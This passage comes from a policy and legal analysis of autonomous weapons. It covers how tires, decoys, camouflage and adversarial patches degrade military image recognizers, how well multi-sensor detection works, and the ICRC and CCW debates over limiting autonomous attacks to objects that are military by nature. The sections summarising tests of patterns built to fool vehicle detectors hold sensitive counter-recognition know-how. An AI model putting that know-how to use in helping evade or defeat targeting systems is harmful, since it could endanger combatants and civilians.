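In 2023, satellite images showed tires laid across the wings and fuselages of Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels-2, a Russian airbase about 300 miles from Ukraine. Some observers thought the tires protected the aircraft from drones. Another explanation is that the tires break up the aircraft's outline for weapons that compare a camera image with stored ones.

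Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command, described this effect at a September 2024 event transcribed in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024). With tires on top of the wings, she said, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She called the tires a "classic unclassified example" but gave no failure rate. Her point was that soldiers need to be able to retrain such models quickly when an enemy changes what it does. She named neither Russia nor missiles in that passage, although The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presented her remark as American confirmation of Russia's motive.

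Russia has also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, next to the real aircraft. A recognizer could reject a real bomber covered with tires there and accept a painted one.

Since the spring of 2024, Russian crews have covered some tanks with improvised sheet-metal shells, creating what are known as "turtle tanks". The shells are meant to set off a drone's charge before it reaches the armor, but they also hide the turret and much of the hull, which are probably the parts a recognizer relies on most. From above, such a tank looks like a moving shed. A developer can add pictures of these tanks to the class "tank", but the class then includes vehicles that look more like covered trailers and large farm machines.

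### Tests with altered vehicles

The clearest figures on ordinary camouflage come from a TNO study, *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026). Stein, Eker and colleagues trained a network on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on seven of these types. Average precision was 86.6 percent for bare vehicles and 56.8 percent for camouflaged ones. It was lowest for vehicles covered with branches (54.1 percent) and nets (60.4 percent). With multispectral camouflage, which is meant to work against several kinds of sensor, it was 75.4 percent on the four types tested, because this camouflage changes a vehicle's surface more than its outline.

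Most of the photographs were close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle remained easy to see. The network's main difficulty was telling the types apart, and six of the seven have similar barrels, turrets and tracks. If all seven were on a weapon's list, mistaking one for another would not save the vehicle. In images from a drone, the vehicle appears much smaller, and camouflage may keep the network from finding it at all.

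Stein and colleagues recovered part of the loss by adding computer-generated pictures of camouflaged vehicles to the training set. The score on real camouflage rose to 69.9 percent, and the score on bare vehicles hardly changed. Because all 15 classes were military, the test cannot show whether retraining avoids the trade-off between catching disguised tanks and sparing civilian vehicles, such as tractors under tarpaulins.

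Other researchers print patterns computed to confuse a particular neural network. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, first inserted such patterns into aerial photographs of cars. A computed pattern on the roof lowered the detector's average precision from 56 to 6 percent. A random pattern lowered it to 20 percent, so much of the drop came from covering the roof.

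The effect was weaker outdoors but did not disappear. The testers put printed sheets on or around three real cars and filmed them from heights of about 40 and 60 meters. The network's confidence averaged between 20 and 75 percent of its normal level. Sheets on the roof generally worked better than sheets around the car, although the reverse was true in the computer tests. The conditions made it easier for the pattern to work, since the network was YOLOv3, a 2018 design, and the testers knew everything about it. Woo and Lee cite an earlier work for the outdoor results, so the footage may be older than their paper.

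A lower average score does not necessarily protect the vehicle. A car that normally scores 0.95 would score 0.71 under the weakest of these effects and 0.19 under the strongest, both below a threshold of 0.9. But a drone checks several frames a second, and a single frame from an angle where the score exceeds the threshold may be enough to set off an attack.

Most of the other physical tests used scale models. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a patterned 1:18 model evaded detectors in 66 to 73 percent of physical tests, less often than in simulation. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports tests on 1:24 models of an Audi. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that average precision fell by at least 47.1 percent, but on edited photographs. Its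 physical test used patterns projected onto small models.

Armies may also find such patterns impractical. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) notes that many are conspicuous and use colors that are hard to reproduce in pigments and textiles. A conspicuous pattern could reveal a tank to people even if it hid the tank from a recognizer. Every army already has branches and nets, and for now the evidence that they hinder recognition is stronger than the evidence that calculated patterns do.

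### Can more sensors defeat decoys?

The simplest decoys, such as a plywood gun, can fool a camera but not a heat sensor or a radar, as engineers often point out. They have no warm engine, and plywood reflects radar waves much less than metal does. A weapon that attacks only if its camera, heat sensor and radar all detect a target should therefore ignore a wooden howitzer. It might still attack some of the early HIMARS copies, because those were wooden frames on pickup trucks, with real engines and metal bodies.

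Decoy makers have adapted their products to fool more kinds of sensor. Metinvest added enough metal to its plywood copies to make them convincing, according to RBC-Ukraine, and its latest HIMARS copies are metal and contain sources of heat and radar signals, the NZ Herald reports. Interia's *Wielkie zakupy u sojusznika, Rosja zaopatruje się na potęgę. Nowe ustalenia* describes a promotional video by the Chinese manufacturer Gauss, in which a saleswoman says that a customer ordered 500 inflatable tanks and then asked for heating pads and metallic paint. The order may be invented to promote the product. But heating pads and paint are cheap, so adding a sensor to the weapon may cost the attacker more than fooling it costs the decoy maker.

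Requiring sensors to agree also helps disguised vehicles, because a crew then has to defeat only one sensor. Suppose each of three sensors accepts a netted tank 70 percent of the time and a civilian truck 10 percent of the time, and their errors are independent:

| The weapon attacks if | Netted tank | Civilian truck |
|---|---|---|
| all three sensors accept | 34% | 0.1% |
| at least two accept | 78% | 2.8% |
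| any one accepts | 97% | 27% |

The middle rule does better than a single sensor on both counts, so combining sensors can help. But this assumes that the sensors err independently, which is doubtful. A tractor that has been plowing is warm, made of metal and several meters long. Heat and radar sensors would correctly identify it as a working vehicle, leaving only the camera to distinguish it from a tank. Additional sensors therefore do more to prevent munitions from being wasted on plywood decoys than to prevent attacks on farmers.

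Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, tested a similar rule with a drone. The drone carried a heat camera, a camera for 25 bands of mostly near-infrared light, and a camera that measures polarization, the direction in which light waves vibrate. The polarization of reflected light depends partly on the material that reflects it. The software accepted an object if at least two sensors detected it or if one detected it with high confidence. It found 70 percent of the camouflaged vehicles, compared with 52 to 62 percent for single sensors. About 90 percent of its detections were correct, roughly the same as for single sensors.

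Three in ten still went undetected. In one example the heat camera missed a metal tank, because metal surfaces often emit little heat radiation and reflect that of their surroundings. Wang and colleagues tested no radar. They treated metal and plastic tanks as separate classes, which suggests that such sensors could help expose inflatable copies, but the overall scores do not show how often the network confused the two.

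Watching an object for longer may reveal more than adding another sensor would. A real air-defense battery receives fuel, changes crews and leaves tracks in the mud. The War Zone reports that General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the U.S. Air Force, said an inflatable F-35 would not convince anyone by itself and that decoys need to imitate a "pattern of life". Ukraine's Patriot decoy teams do this. An intelligence officer who follows a suspicious battery for days may notice that no fuel truck ever comes, but a loitering munition that attacks within seconds of detecting the battery has no time to notice.

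### Who is harmed when a weapon attacks a decoy

A decoy in an empty field does its job when an attacker wastes a munition on it, since the decoy is cheap, although the soldiers who look after decoys take a considerable risk. The strike is still a false engagement by the strict definition, because the target only looks like a tank. A count of false engagements that does not separate decoys from civilian vehicles could therefore make a weapon appear more dangerous to civilians than it is.

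Decoys in fields can protect civilians by using up munitions, but they can endanger civilians if the attacker fires more munitions to compensate. Suppose 100 munitions each search a separate area with one real target and enough civilian lookalikes for a *λ* of 0.1. About 86 hit their target and 5 hit a civilian vehicle. If the defender puts five convincing decoys in each area, about 18 hit a real target and fewer than 2 hit a civilian vehicle. An attacker who still wants 86 hits on real targets then needs almost five times as many munitions, and if the defender keeps replacing the decoys, about 8 of those munitions will hit civilian vehicles.

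A decoy placed beside houses may draw an attack that would not otherwise have happened there, and the explosion harms residents just as an attack on a real tank would. The defender who chose the site bears much of the blame. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, requires each side to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. Lawyers could dispute whether an inflatable tank is a military objective. The attacker still has a duty to take precautions, whatever the defender has done. A recognizer that classifies only the vehicle does not take the houses into account, so the attacker has to exclude built-up areas from the search or have a person check the surroundings.

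A farmer whose tractor resembles a listed vehicle does not know what the recognizer responds to, so he cannot avoid resembling a target. Neither army gains anything from his death. Disguised military vehicles increase his risk if the attacker responds by loosening the recognizer's threshold. Some decoys increase it more directly. UA.News' *Rosja zakupiła w Chinach nadmuchiwane makiety sprzętu wojskowego za 120 mln dolarów* reports that Russian soldiers have placed dummy gunners on old cars to imitate the mobile teams that shoot down drones. If Ukraine put such teams on its list of allowed targets, the recognizer would have to distinguish an old car with a gunner from an old car with somebody standing next to it.

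### Ruses and perfidy

The law permits nearly all of the deception described here as ruses of war. Additional Protocol I lists camouflage and decoys as examples. Inflatable tanks, nets, tires on wings and false radar signals all mislead the enemy about where military equipment is.

The treaty prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by making him believe that the law entitles him to protection or obliges him to give it, with the intention of betraying that belief. A crew that poses as civilians in a farm truck to get close to enemy soldiers and then opens fire on them commits perfidy. The case is less clear if the crew only wants to drive past a drone unharmed, because it does not use the disguise to kill, injure or capture anyone. The crew may still break other rules. For example, if it paints a red cross on the truck, it misuses a protected emblem even if it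 never fires.

The treaty's drafters had human enemies in mind. A printed pattern might cause a recognizer to label a tank as a bus, even though any person can see that it is a tank. The pattern doesn't lead any person to believe that the tank is protected, so it looks more like camouflage than like a false red cross. The law is less settled if the attacker relies entirely on the recognizer to decide what is civilian, and the tank's crew knows this and uses the pattern to get within firing range.

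## The legal argument for listing only objects that are military by nature

An army could put any kind of object on an allowed list, including delivery trucks and bridges. The ICRC wants a new treaty to rule this out and permit autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC (2021) first offered this limit as one example of how states might restrict the types of target. In its October 2025 paper, the ICRC says new rules must include it. The ICRC bases its argument on how the laws of war define a lawful target.

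### What makes an object a lawful target

Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either condition is legally a civilian object, whatever it looks like.

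The Israeli legal scholar Yoram Dinstein, in *Legitimate Military Objectives Under the Current Jus in Bello*, explains the four ways in which an object can contribute:

- Nature is the object's inherent character. A tank is an example, because armies have no use for it except to fight.
- Location can turn a piece of land into a target, such as a mountain pass that enemy troops need to cross.
- Purpose means intended future use. If a government openly plans to turn a luxury liner into a troop ship when it mobilizes, the enemy may attack the liner at the outbreak of war, provided it has stopped carrying passengers.
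- Use means what the object is doing now. In September 1914 the French army requisitioned Paris taxis to take reserves to the front on the Marne. The taxis were military objectives while they carried soldiers, but not while they carried paying customers.

A camera can distinguish a tank from a taxi, but it rarely shows whether the people in the taxi are soldiers, and it cannot show what a government plans to do with a passenger liner.

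Lawyers disagree about how far the definition of a military objective extends. The United States would replace "military action" with a phrase that also covers an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability. It cites the raw cotton that Union troops destroyed in the American Civil War because cotton sales paid for Confederate weapons. Dinstein objects that almost any civilian activity could count as sustaining a war. An allowed list confined to objects that are military by nature avoids this dispute, because cotton is not military by nature under either view.

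Listing only objects that are military by nature would still leave room for dispute about what "nature" covers. No binding list of such objects exists. Dinstein's list begins with bases, weapons and military vehicles, but it also includes power plants that serve the military, main railroads, major highways and their bridges. The ICRC's examples are much narrower: weapons, military radars, and typical military vehicles such as tanks, armored personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships. By contrast, it cites a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross as an object that becomes a target only through its circumstances. A treaty that used the phrase "military by nature" without defining it would leave a state free to put highway bridges on its list.

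### The ICRC's argument

The argument starts from the requirement that the person who uses a weapon be able to anticipate, control and limit its effects. With an autonomous weapon, that person has to judge every possible strike when activating it. The ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack that begins at activation. It acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this, but points to the law on landmines, where several rules on attacks apply as soon as someone lays the mine. According to Article 36, most commentators think that one attack can include several uses of force against several targets. If they are right, a commander could assess a series of strikes together but would still have to do so before knowing what the weapon will hit.

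Such a judgment is possible only if the target's legal status is unlikely to change before the strike. A truck that an army has borrowed to take soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while it does so. For an object that is military by purpose, the attacker must infer the enemy's intentions from clues that the ICRC considers too varied to write into a target profile. If there is doubt whether the enemy is using a normally civilian object for military action, Article 52(3) requires the attacker to presume that it is not.

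Tanks, warships and military radars contribute to military action because of what they are, so their status varies less. They are also easier to tell from civilian objects. The ICRC argues that a weapon that searches for the signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, whereas one set to search for utility trucks used by soldiers could easily attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. It concludes that the list should contain only objects that are military by nature.

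The ICRC says that listing only objects that are military by nature lowers the risk of attacking a protected object. It also wants limits on area, duration and number of attacks, the absence of civilians, and a person who can intervene. A launch can still be unlawful when the target class is military by nature. The ICRC would call it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against troop carriers where the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. In the earlier example of a district with 980 civilian vehicles and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a commander should expect about ten of those vehicles to match the profile. By this standard, sending a weapon to search that whole district would be unlawful, even if its only listed targets were tanks.

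### Does a tank stay a lawful target?

The military advantage of destroying a tank can change even though the tank's nature does not. Destroying a tank that has already burned out gives the attacker no advantage, so the wreck is a civilian object under the two conditions of Article 52(2). Dinstein gives less weight to circumstances. He considers objects that are military by nature to be lawful targets automatically, and says that even deserted barracks remain a military objective. If he is right, the status of such objects is roughly stable enough to support the ICRC's argument.

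The barracks example works because troops can move back in. The same reasoning applies to a tank whose crew left it when the fuel ran out, since the enemy could tow it away and use it again, but not to a burned-out hull. A recognizer that classifies vehicles by shape may not be able to tell the abandoned tank from the hull.

Museum pieces match the profile even better. For Ukraine's attack on Russian airbases, developers reportedly trained their software on old bombers in a museum in Poltava. A weapon with that software would probably recognize the museum's bombers better than anything else. In August 2022 Ukraine lined up wrecked Russian tanks on Kyiv's main street, and crowds came to see them. A strike on a wreck in an empty field only wastes a munition, but a strike on an exhibit could kill visitors. A weapon could be programmed to attack only targets with warm engines, which would rule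 out wrecks and exhibits but also working tanks that have been parked overnight.

Anti-radiation weapons largely avoid this problem, because an abandoned or exhibited radar does not transmit. A signal is evidence that somebody is operating the radar. The military advantage of destroying it is also easier to establish in advance. The ICRC accepts that when an army sends loitering munitions against radars as part of an attack on a whole air-defense system, it may judge the value of each strike in light of that larger attack. If the attacker's aircraft are about to fly through the area, destroying any radar that guides missiles there will help them.

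Surrender is harder to deal with, because the law protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender but there is no single agreed way to do so. The ICRC notes that some states regard a white flag as a sign of surrender and others only as a request to talk. A tank crew might open the hatches, turn the turret backward or climb out with their hands up. A gunner who saw them would have to spare them, and could wait until they had walked away before destroying the tank. A weapon that recognizes only the vehicle would strike at once. Dinstein points out that retreat alone gives no protection, because soldiers who flee may fight again. The law therefore allows an autonomous weapon to attack a retreating column, although crews in retreat are probably more likely than others to surrender.

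A target's chance of losing its status as a lawful target depends on how long the weapon has been active as well as on the target's class. Suppose, with invented figures, that one tank in 200 stops being a lawful target in any given hour because its crew surrenders or fire destroys it. Over a nine-hour search, about 4 percent of the tanks that were lawful targets at activation would lose that status. Suppose also that trucks carry troops for an hour on average before returning to civilian work. A truck carrying troops at activation would then have about a 3 percent chance of losing that status within two minutes, close to a tank's chance over nine hours.

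However, the comparison favors the truck because it assumes somebody has seen the truck carrying soldiers. A weapon with "truck" on its list would also attack trucks that have never carried any. The better reason for preferring tanks to trucks is that an intact enemy tank is almost certainly a lawful target when the search begins, even if nobody has seen it. The time that passes after that matters for both, and only a limit on how long the search lasts can reduce it.

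### Ambulances, peacekeepers and police

An object can be military by nature without being easy to recognize. Dinstein counts "military vehicles of all types" as military by nature, which includes the cargo trucks and pickups that armies buy from the same factories as civilians. An army truck's status as a target is as stable as a tank's, but a camera may not be able to distinguish it from a civilian truck. The ICRC's conclusion therefore holds only for classes that are both military by nature and easy to recognize, which seems to be what it means by "typical military vehicles".

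Even some typical military vehicles are protected from attack. Many armies use armored personnel carriers as ambulances. The Geneva Conventions protect mobile medical units even though they belong to the armed forces, so an armored ambulance can match an entry on the list and still be unlawful to attack. Its red cross only marks this protection, so the crew remains protected even if mud covers the cross. The Brimstone missile had four kinds of target, including armored personnel carriers, but its radar could not detect a painted cross.

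United Nations peacekeepers use armored carriers too, usually painted white. The peacekeepers are entitled to the same protection as civilians as long as they take no part in the fighting. White paint helps identify their vehicles on camera in daylight, but not on radar or on a heat sensor at night. Even on camera, the vehicles can be hard to tell apart in winter, when armies paint their own white to match the snow.

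Police forces also have armored vehicles, some of them retired from military service. Dinstein writes that police officers are lawful targets only if a state has incorporated them into its armed forces or if they take part in hostilities. An attacker can find out whether a state has incorporated its police, but not by looking at the vehicle. If half of a country's wheeled armored vehicles belonged to an ordinary police force, a flawless recognizer could still lead a weapon to the wrong vehicle half the time.

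Narrower entries reduce these risks. "Main battle tank" is a much safer entry than "armored vehicle", because peacekeepers and police rarely use such tanks and few armies turn them into ambulances. "Self-propelled gun" is probably safer too, since neither police nor medics need artillery. Armored personnel carriers are a poor choice for autonomous attack, even though the ICRC lists them as an example of objects that are military by nature.

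### Whose tank is it?

A tank also has to belong to the enemy. The ICRC's examples include "enemy weapons", but whether a tank is the enemy's depends on who has it now, not on its nature. In Ukraine, both armies use Soviet-designed tanks such as the T-72 and infantry fighting vehicles such as the BMP-2, and each has captured vehicles from the other and sent them back into battle.

Suppose a weapon searches an area containing 30 enemy T-72s and 10 friendly ones, and its recognizer never mistakes anything else for a T-72. If the weapon is equally likely to find any of them first, one attack in four will hit its own side. Better recognition of vehicle types would not reduce that rate. The attacker gains no military advantage from destroying its own tank, so the tank arguably fails the second condition of Article 52(2), but the recognizer cannot apply that condition.

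Crews in Ukraine have painted letters, crosses and other marks on their vehicles so that their own side can recognize them. A target profile could require an enemy mark as well as the shape of a tank. This would help until mud covered the mark or the enemy stopped using it. Radio transponders can identify friendly vehicles, but a vehicle that does not reply is not necessarily hostile. Ambulances and farm vehicles would not reply, and friendly equipment can fail, as electronic identification did around the Patriot batteries in Iraq.

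The remaining option is to search only where the attacker has no vehicles, for instance 30 kilometers behind the enemy's front line. But more civilians live and drive there than at the front, so the commander would reduce the risk to friendly crews by increasing the risk to civilians. A drone could also stray across a border, as NATO's missile did in Bulgaria in 1999. Several of Ukraine's neighbors have Soviet-designed tanks, so the drone could find a T-72 that belongs to a country not at war.

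Friendly fire is a weaker objection to the ICRC's argument than armored ambulances are, because the argument is about protecting civilians and people who are out of the fight, not the attacker's own troops. Armies also have strong reasons to prevent friendly fire. But the risk still means that a commander cannot treat a match with a listed class as sufficient grounds for an attack.

### Crews and bystanders

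A weapon limited to tanks will kill the soldiers inside them. The law does not forbid this, since crew members are combatants and an attacker may kill them unless they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. The ethical objection is that if a machine should not be allowed to select one soldier on foot, it is hard to see why it may select a T-72 with three soldiers inside.

In a 2018 report, the ICRC said that ethical concerns might rule out autonomous weapons against people and even limit those against objects, depending on the danger to human life. The ICRC quotes this report in the notes to its 2021 position. It also quotes Boulanin and colleagues, who wrote that the ethical concerns about targeting humans could also apply to military aircraft, vehicles and buildings with people in them.

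The ICRC's 2025 paper gives mainly legal, not ethical, reasons for banning autonomous attacks on people while allowing some on objects. Whether a person may lawfully be attacked depends on their conduct and intention. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy can be a lawful target while doing so. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to fire. An army that used large numbers of weapons unable to recognize surrender or injury might leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be none.

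The ICRC also points to earlier treaties. States banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 but not anti-vehicle mines. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition is designed to detect and attack a single "target object". Sensor-fuzed shells with two submunitions, such as the SMArt 155, can meet these conditions. These precedents show that states have been willing to treat weapons aimed at people differently from weapons aimed at objects, but they do not show that vehicle crews deserve less protection than infantry.

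Article 36 gives more weight to how a person comes to be killed. It argues that someone should have a reason for killing that particular person, and that a match between sensor data and a stored pattern is not such a reason. This argument applies to a tank crew as well. Article 36 accepts that many of its objections also apply to weapons aimed at objects, but says that these weapons may be justifiable in limited circumstances that nobody has yet defined. It rejects a 2019 German army paper that would have limited a ban to certain lethal weapons intended mainly for use against people.

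As with Canning's proposal to target weapons instead of people, the distinction mainly protects soldiers who have time to get away from the object, and crews often have no warning. The ICRC's point about surrender also applies to a crew inside a tank, who may be wounded or trying to surrender when the weapon arrives. The ICRC's rule would protect infantry and refugees on foot from direct attack but do much less for crews.

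The law forbids an attack when the expected harm to nearby civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Both the harm and the advantage can differ between two tanks of the same model. One may be leading an assault across open fields, while the other waits for repairs beside an apartment block. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon has to compare harm and advantage without knowing which tank the weapon will attack.

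The ICRC therefore wants autonomous weapons used only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A limit on target classes would still matter under that rule, even though the area should contain nothing civilian to attack, because commanders can be wrong about an area, and a bus can drive into it after they have activated the weapon. The list would then be the passengers' only protection unless an operator was watching and could intervene.

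### The case for judging context instead of class

The main alternative is to leave the choice of targets to commanders under existing law. The United States argued for this in a submission to the UN Secretary-General, who had asked for states' views after a General Assembly resolution of December 2023. The United Kingdom also sees no legal gap that new rules would need to fill.

The United States begins with the principle that the law imposes duties on people, not machines. The commander must have good grounds for relying on the weapon in the situation at hand, but the weapon itself does not have to work out whether a truck is civilian. The United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and Britain proposed draft articles that would require this reliance to be in good faith, with due diligence and in light of the information available. Whether reliance is lawful may depend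 on how well the weapon is likely to perform, what alternatives there are and how urgent the situation is. It may therefore be lawful in one attack and unlawful in another on the same kind of object.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (international humanitarian law), a reply to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, the American legal scholar Michael Schmitt (2013) distinguishes weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons that are used unlawfully. Biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy soldiers, while a rifle is lawful but can be used unlawfully to shoot a civilian. In Schmitt's view, critics of autonomous weapons confuse the two questions. On this reasoning, a weapon that cannot tell a truck from a tank might still be lawful in a desert where the only vehicles are tanks.

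Many of the cases in this section support the American position. A rule based on class would allow attacks on a museum tank or an armored ambulance, so other rules would have to prevent them. It would also forbid an autonomous attack on a truck full of ammunition on an empty desert road. A commander who knows the circumstances could decide all three cases correctly. The draft articles would also let commanders use autonomous weapons to keep the enemy out of a place that is itself a military objective, as a mountain pass could be, provided the weapons are used within that place. The ICRC's rule would exclude this because the pass is a target by location, not by nature.

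The United States also argues that new restrictions could harm civilians by preventing the use of more precise weapons while armies keep using crude ones. Suppose an enemy brings ammunition to the front every night in requisitioned civilian trucks, on a road closed to civilians that passes 300 meters from a village. A list limited to objects that are military by nature would prevent an autonomous drone from attacking the trucks. The commander might then shell the road with unguided artillery, provided the expected harm to civilians was not excessive, and some shells could land in the village, leaving the villagers worse off than if a drone had struck only the trucks.

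The ICRC replies that the drone should also be compared with methods other than artillery. The duty to take precautions may require the commander to choose any feasible method that would harm fewer civilians, including a drone with a human pilot. This answers the objection where a pilot can keep a radio link, but it is less convincing where jamming has cut the link. Jamming is a main reason armies in Ukraine want autonomous drones.

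The American evidence is weaker than the argument. The United States says that armed forces have for decades used weapons that select and attack targets, without legal controversy, and names the Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx systems. These mainly defend against missiles and military aircraft, which are military by nature, so their record supports the ICRC's limit at least as much as it undermines it. The record shows little about how autonomous weapons would perform against requisitioned trucks. Patriots also shot down two allied aircraft by mistake in 2003.

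Good faith and due diligence are also hard for outsiders to check, because they depend on what a commander knew at the time. The ICRC adds that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law, so commanders in different armies may apply the same words differently. A treaty would at least give commanders a common rule.

The case for allowing only objects that are military by nature is strongest when a weapon searches a large area for a long time. If it searches a whole district for nine hours, the commander knows almost nothing about the particular object it will find except its class on the list. A commander who uses the weapon on a closed road for ten minutes may have good evidence that every truck there is carrying ammunition, and a ban on attacking trucks would then do little to protect civilians.

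## Rules and proposals that limit types of target

Apart from the treaties on mines and cluster munitions, no treaty in force limits the classes of target an autonomous weapon may attack. States have discussed such a limit in Geneva, the ICRC and campaign groups have proposed wording for one, and the United States has an internal directive that takes the type of target into account. These texts are easiest to compare by applying each to the same example, an army that wants to allow its weapons to attack four classes of target: main battle tanks, air-defense radars, cargo trucks and soldiers.

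### Taking soldiers and trucks off the list

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons from targeting people. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) makes the same demand, citing algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity. Such a ban would take soldiers off the army's list and leave the other three classes. Human Rights Watch also wants to prohibit weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control. This second prohibition could rule out a weapon altogether, but it would not determine which classes the army should leave out.

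The ICRC would also remove cargo trucks from the list of targets. In 2021, it recommended a ban on targeting people and limits on types of target, and on August 28, 2026, it turned both into draft clauses. The first clause in the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording closely follows the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. The clause would also cover any weapon whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons".

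This addition would probably deal with the rifle problem in Canning's proposal, because a profile for a rifle in use would nearly always include the person holding it. Motorcycles, which Russian troops have ridden into attacks in Ukraine, are a harder case because a recognizer trained on moving motorcycles learns the shape of a machine with a rider on it. An army and its critics could disagree about whether that profile represents a vehicle or a person. The clause would allow attacks on tanks, despite the crew inside, because a tank's profile does not represent a person.

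The ICRC's other clause would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, because such objects are less likely than other objects to have become civilian by the time of the strike. The clause doesn't list or define these objectives, and the working paper gives examples only in its explanation. The clause would clearly exclude a civilian truck that an army has borrowed, but an army could still argue, as Dinstein does, that its own cargo trucks are military by nature.

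The ICRC's case against weapons that target people now includes their possible use outside the battlefield. Police might use these weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify them. These arguments apply much less to a weapon that can recognize only tanks, since police and criminals would have little use for one.

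### How the Geneva drafts changed

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to agree by consensus on "elements of an instrument", but did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted a text and revised it as the talks went on.

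According to the ICRC, a May 2025 version of the text already contained the restriction to military objectives by nature. The December version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had two clauses that would have affected a list of allowed targets. Under the first, states should limit the scale of an operation, including the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements. Under the second, they should keep the weapons within a defined perimeter and "restrict their use to military objects".

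The ICRC cites this second clause as an example of a restriction to military objectives by nature, but the wording is looser. The clause uses the term "military objects" instead of Additional Protocol I's "military objectives", and it does not mention nature. An army could keep trucks on its list by arguing that a borrowed truck is a military object while it carries soldiers. Taken literally, the clause would exclude soldiers, because they are not objects. Human Rights Watch evidently found this insufficient, since it asked for an explicit ban on targeting people in January 2026, a month after this draft.

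The draft report that the chair circulated on July 7, 2026, no longer included the restriction to military objects. During the final session, which began on August 31, he also proposed removing the reference to the number of engagements. His proposed clause on the scale of the operation still mentioned types of targets, duration and area.

States disagreed about nearly every part of it. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript of the debate, records that the ICRC asked to restore the words "by nature". Nigeria and Norway wanted to restore the reference to the number of engagements, while Denmark welcomed its removal. China found the references to duration and area too limiting and apparently wanted to keep only the reference to types of targets.

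Norway argued that a weapon should need new authorization after a certain number of attacks. Suppose a drone carries six small missiles and its recognition software misclassifies a local type of tractor as a tank. Without a limit, it could attack six tractors. If it needs new authorization after two attacks, somebody may look at the wreckage before it fires the third missile. A list of target classes can't prevent the repeated attacks, because the software classifies each tractor as a listed target.

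The clause also gave little guidance on which targets to exclude. The ICRC pointed out that the measures set no thresholds, such as a maximum area or duration. They set none for target types either. The army's list would have been acceptable with all four classes on it, because it still limited the weapon to those four. The ICRC also noted that the clause used the word "can", so users had to be able to restrict the weapon but did not necessarily have to do so. A weapon with a menu of target classes would meet that standard even if its user selected every class.

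Some states thought even this went too far. Israel wanted to present the measures as practical tools that states might use "where appropriate", and Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Pakistan and Bangladesh answered that essential safeguards should not become optional. Norway described the chair's compromise as treating the measures as neither mandatory nor optional.

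### What survived in the final report

The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of September 4 to 5, 2026. The final report probably still includes the reference to types of targets. When the chair presented a revised draft on September 3, he said that one of the measures for exercising control essentially followed the group's 2023 report, according to another United Nations transcript. Under the 2023 report, states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. If the final report does include the reference, states were repeating something they had accepted three years earlier.

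The limit on target types may not be in the adopted report, because the text changed again on the last night. Panama complained afterwards that the report lacked some of the practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control, and the limit was guidance of that kind. A government that wants to rely on the limit should check the wording in the adopted document, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. States almost certainly did not restore the restriction to objects that are military by nature. They were removing restrictions that night, and Panama also regretted the absence of critical elements that would protect victims of war.

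Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Two of the cuts it identifies would matter to a list of allowed targets, although none of them concerns types of target.

One change removed the references to design and development. The December draft had said that states must take the restrictions into account when they design and develop a weapon, as well as when they use it. If a limit on target types applies only to use, an army can meet it with an order or a software setting. For example, it could buy a drone able to attack tanks, trucks and people, and tell its soldiers to switch on only "tank". If the limit had to be built into the weapon, a designer might choose a sensor that cannot detect the other classes at all.

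The other cut removed the words predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The ICRC had called the requirement for adequate predictability and reliability essential. An army can list tanks as targets whether its recognition system mistakes one truck in a thousand for a tank or one in ten. The requirement would at least have raised the question of how often the system makes such mistakes.

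Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the adopted text as non-binding, so no state has to remove anything from its target list. The text matters for target lists mainly because it defines the weapons that future rules would cover.

### A class of targets is not a group of targets

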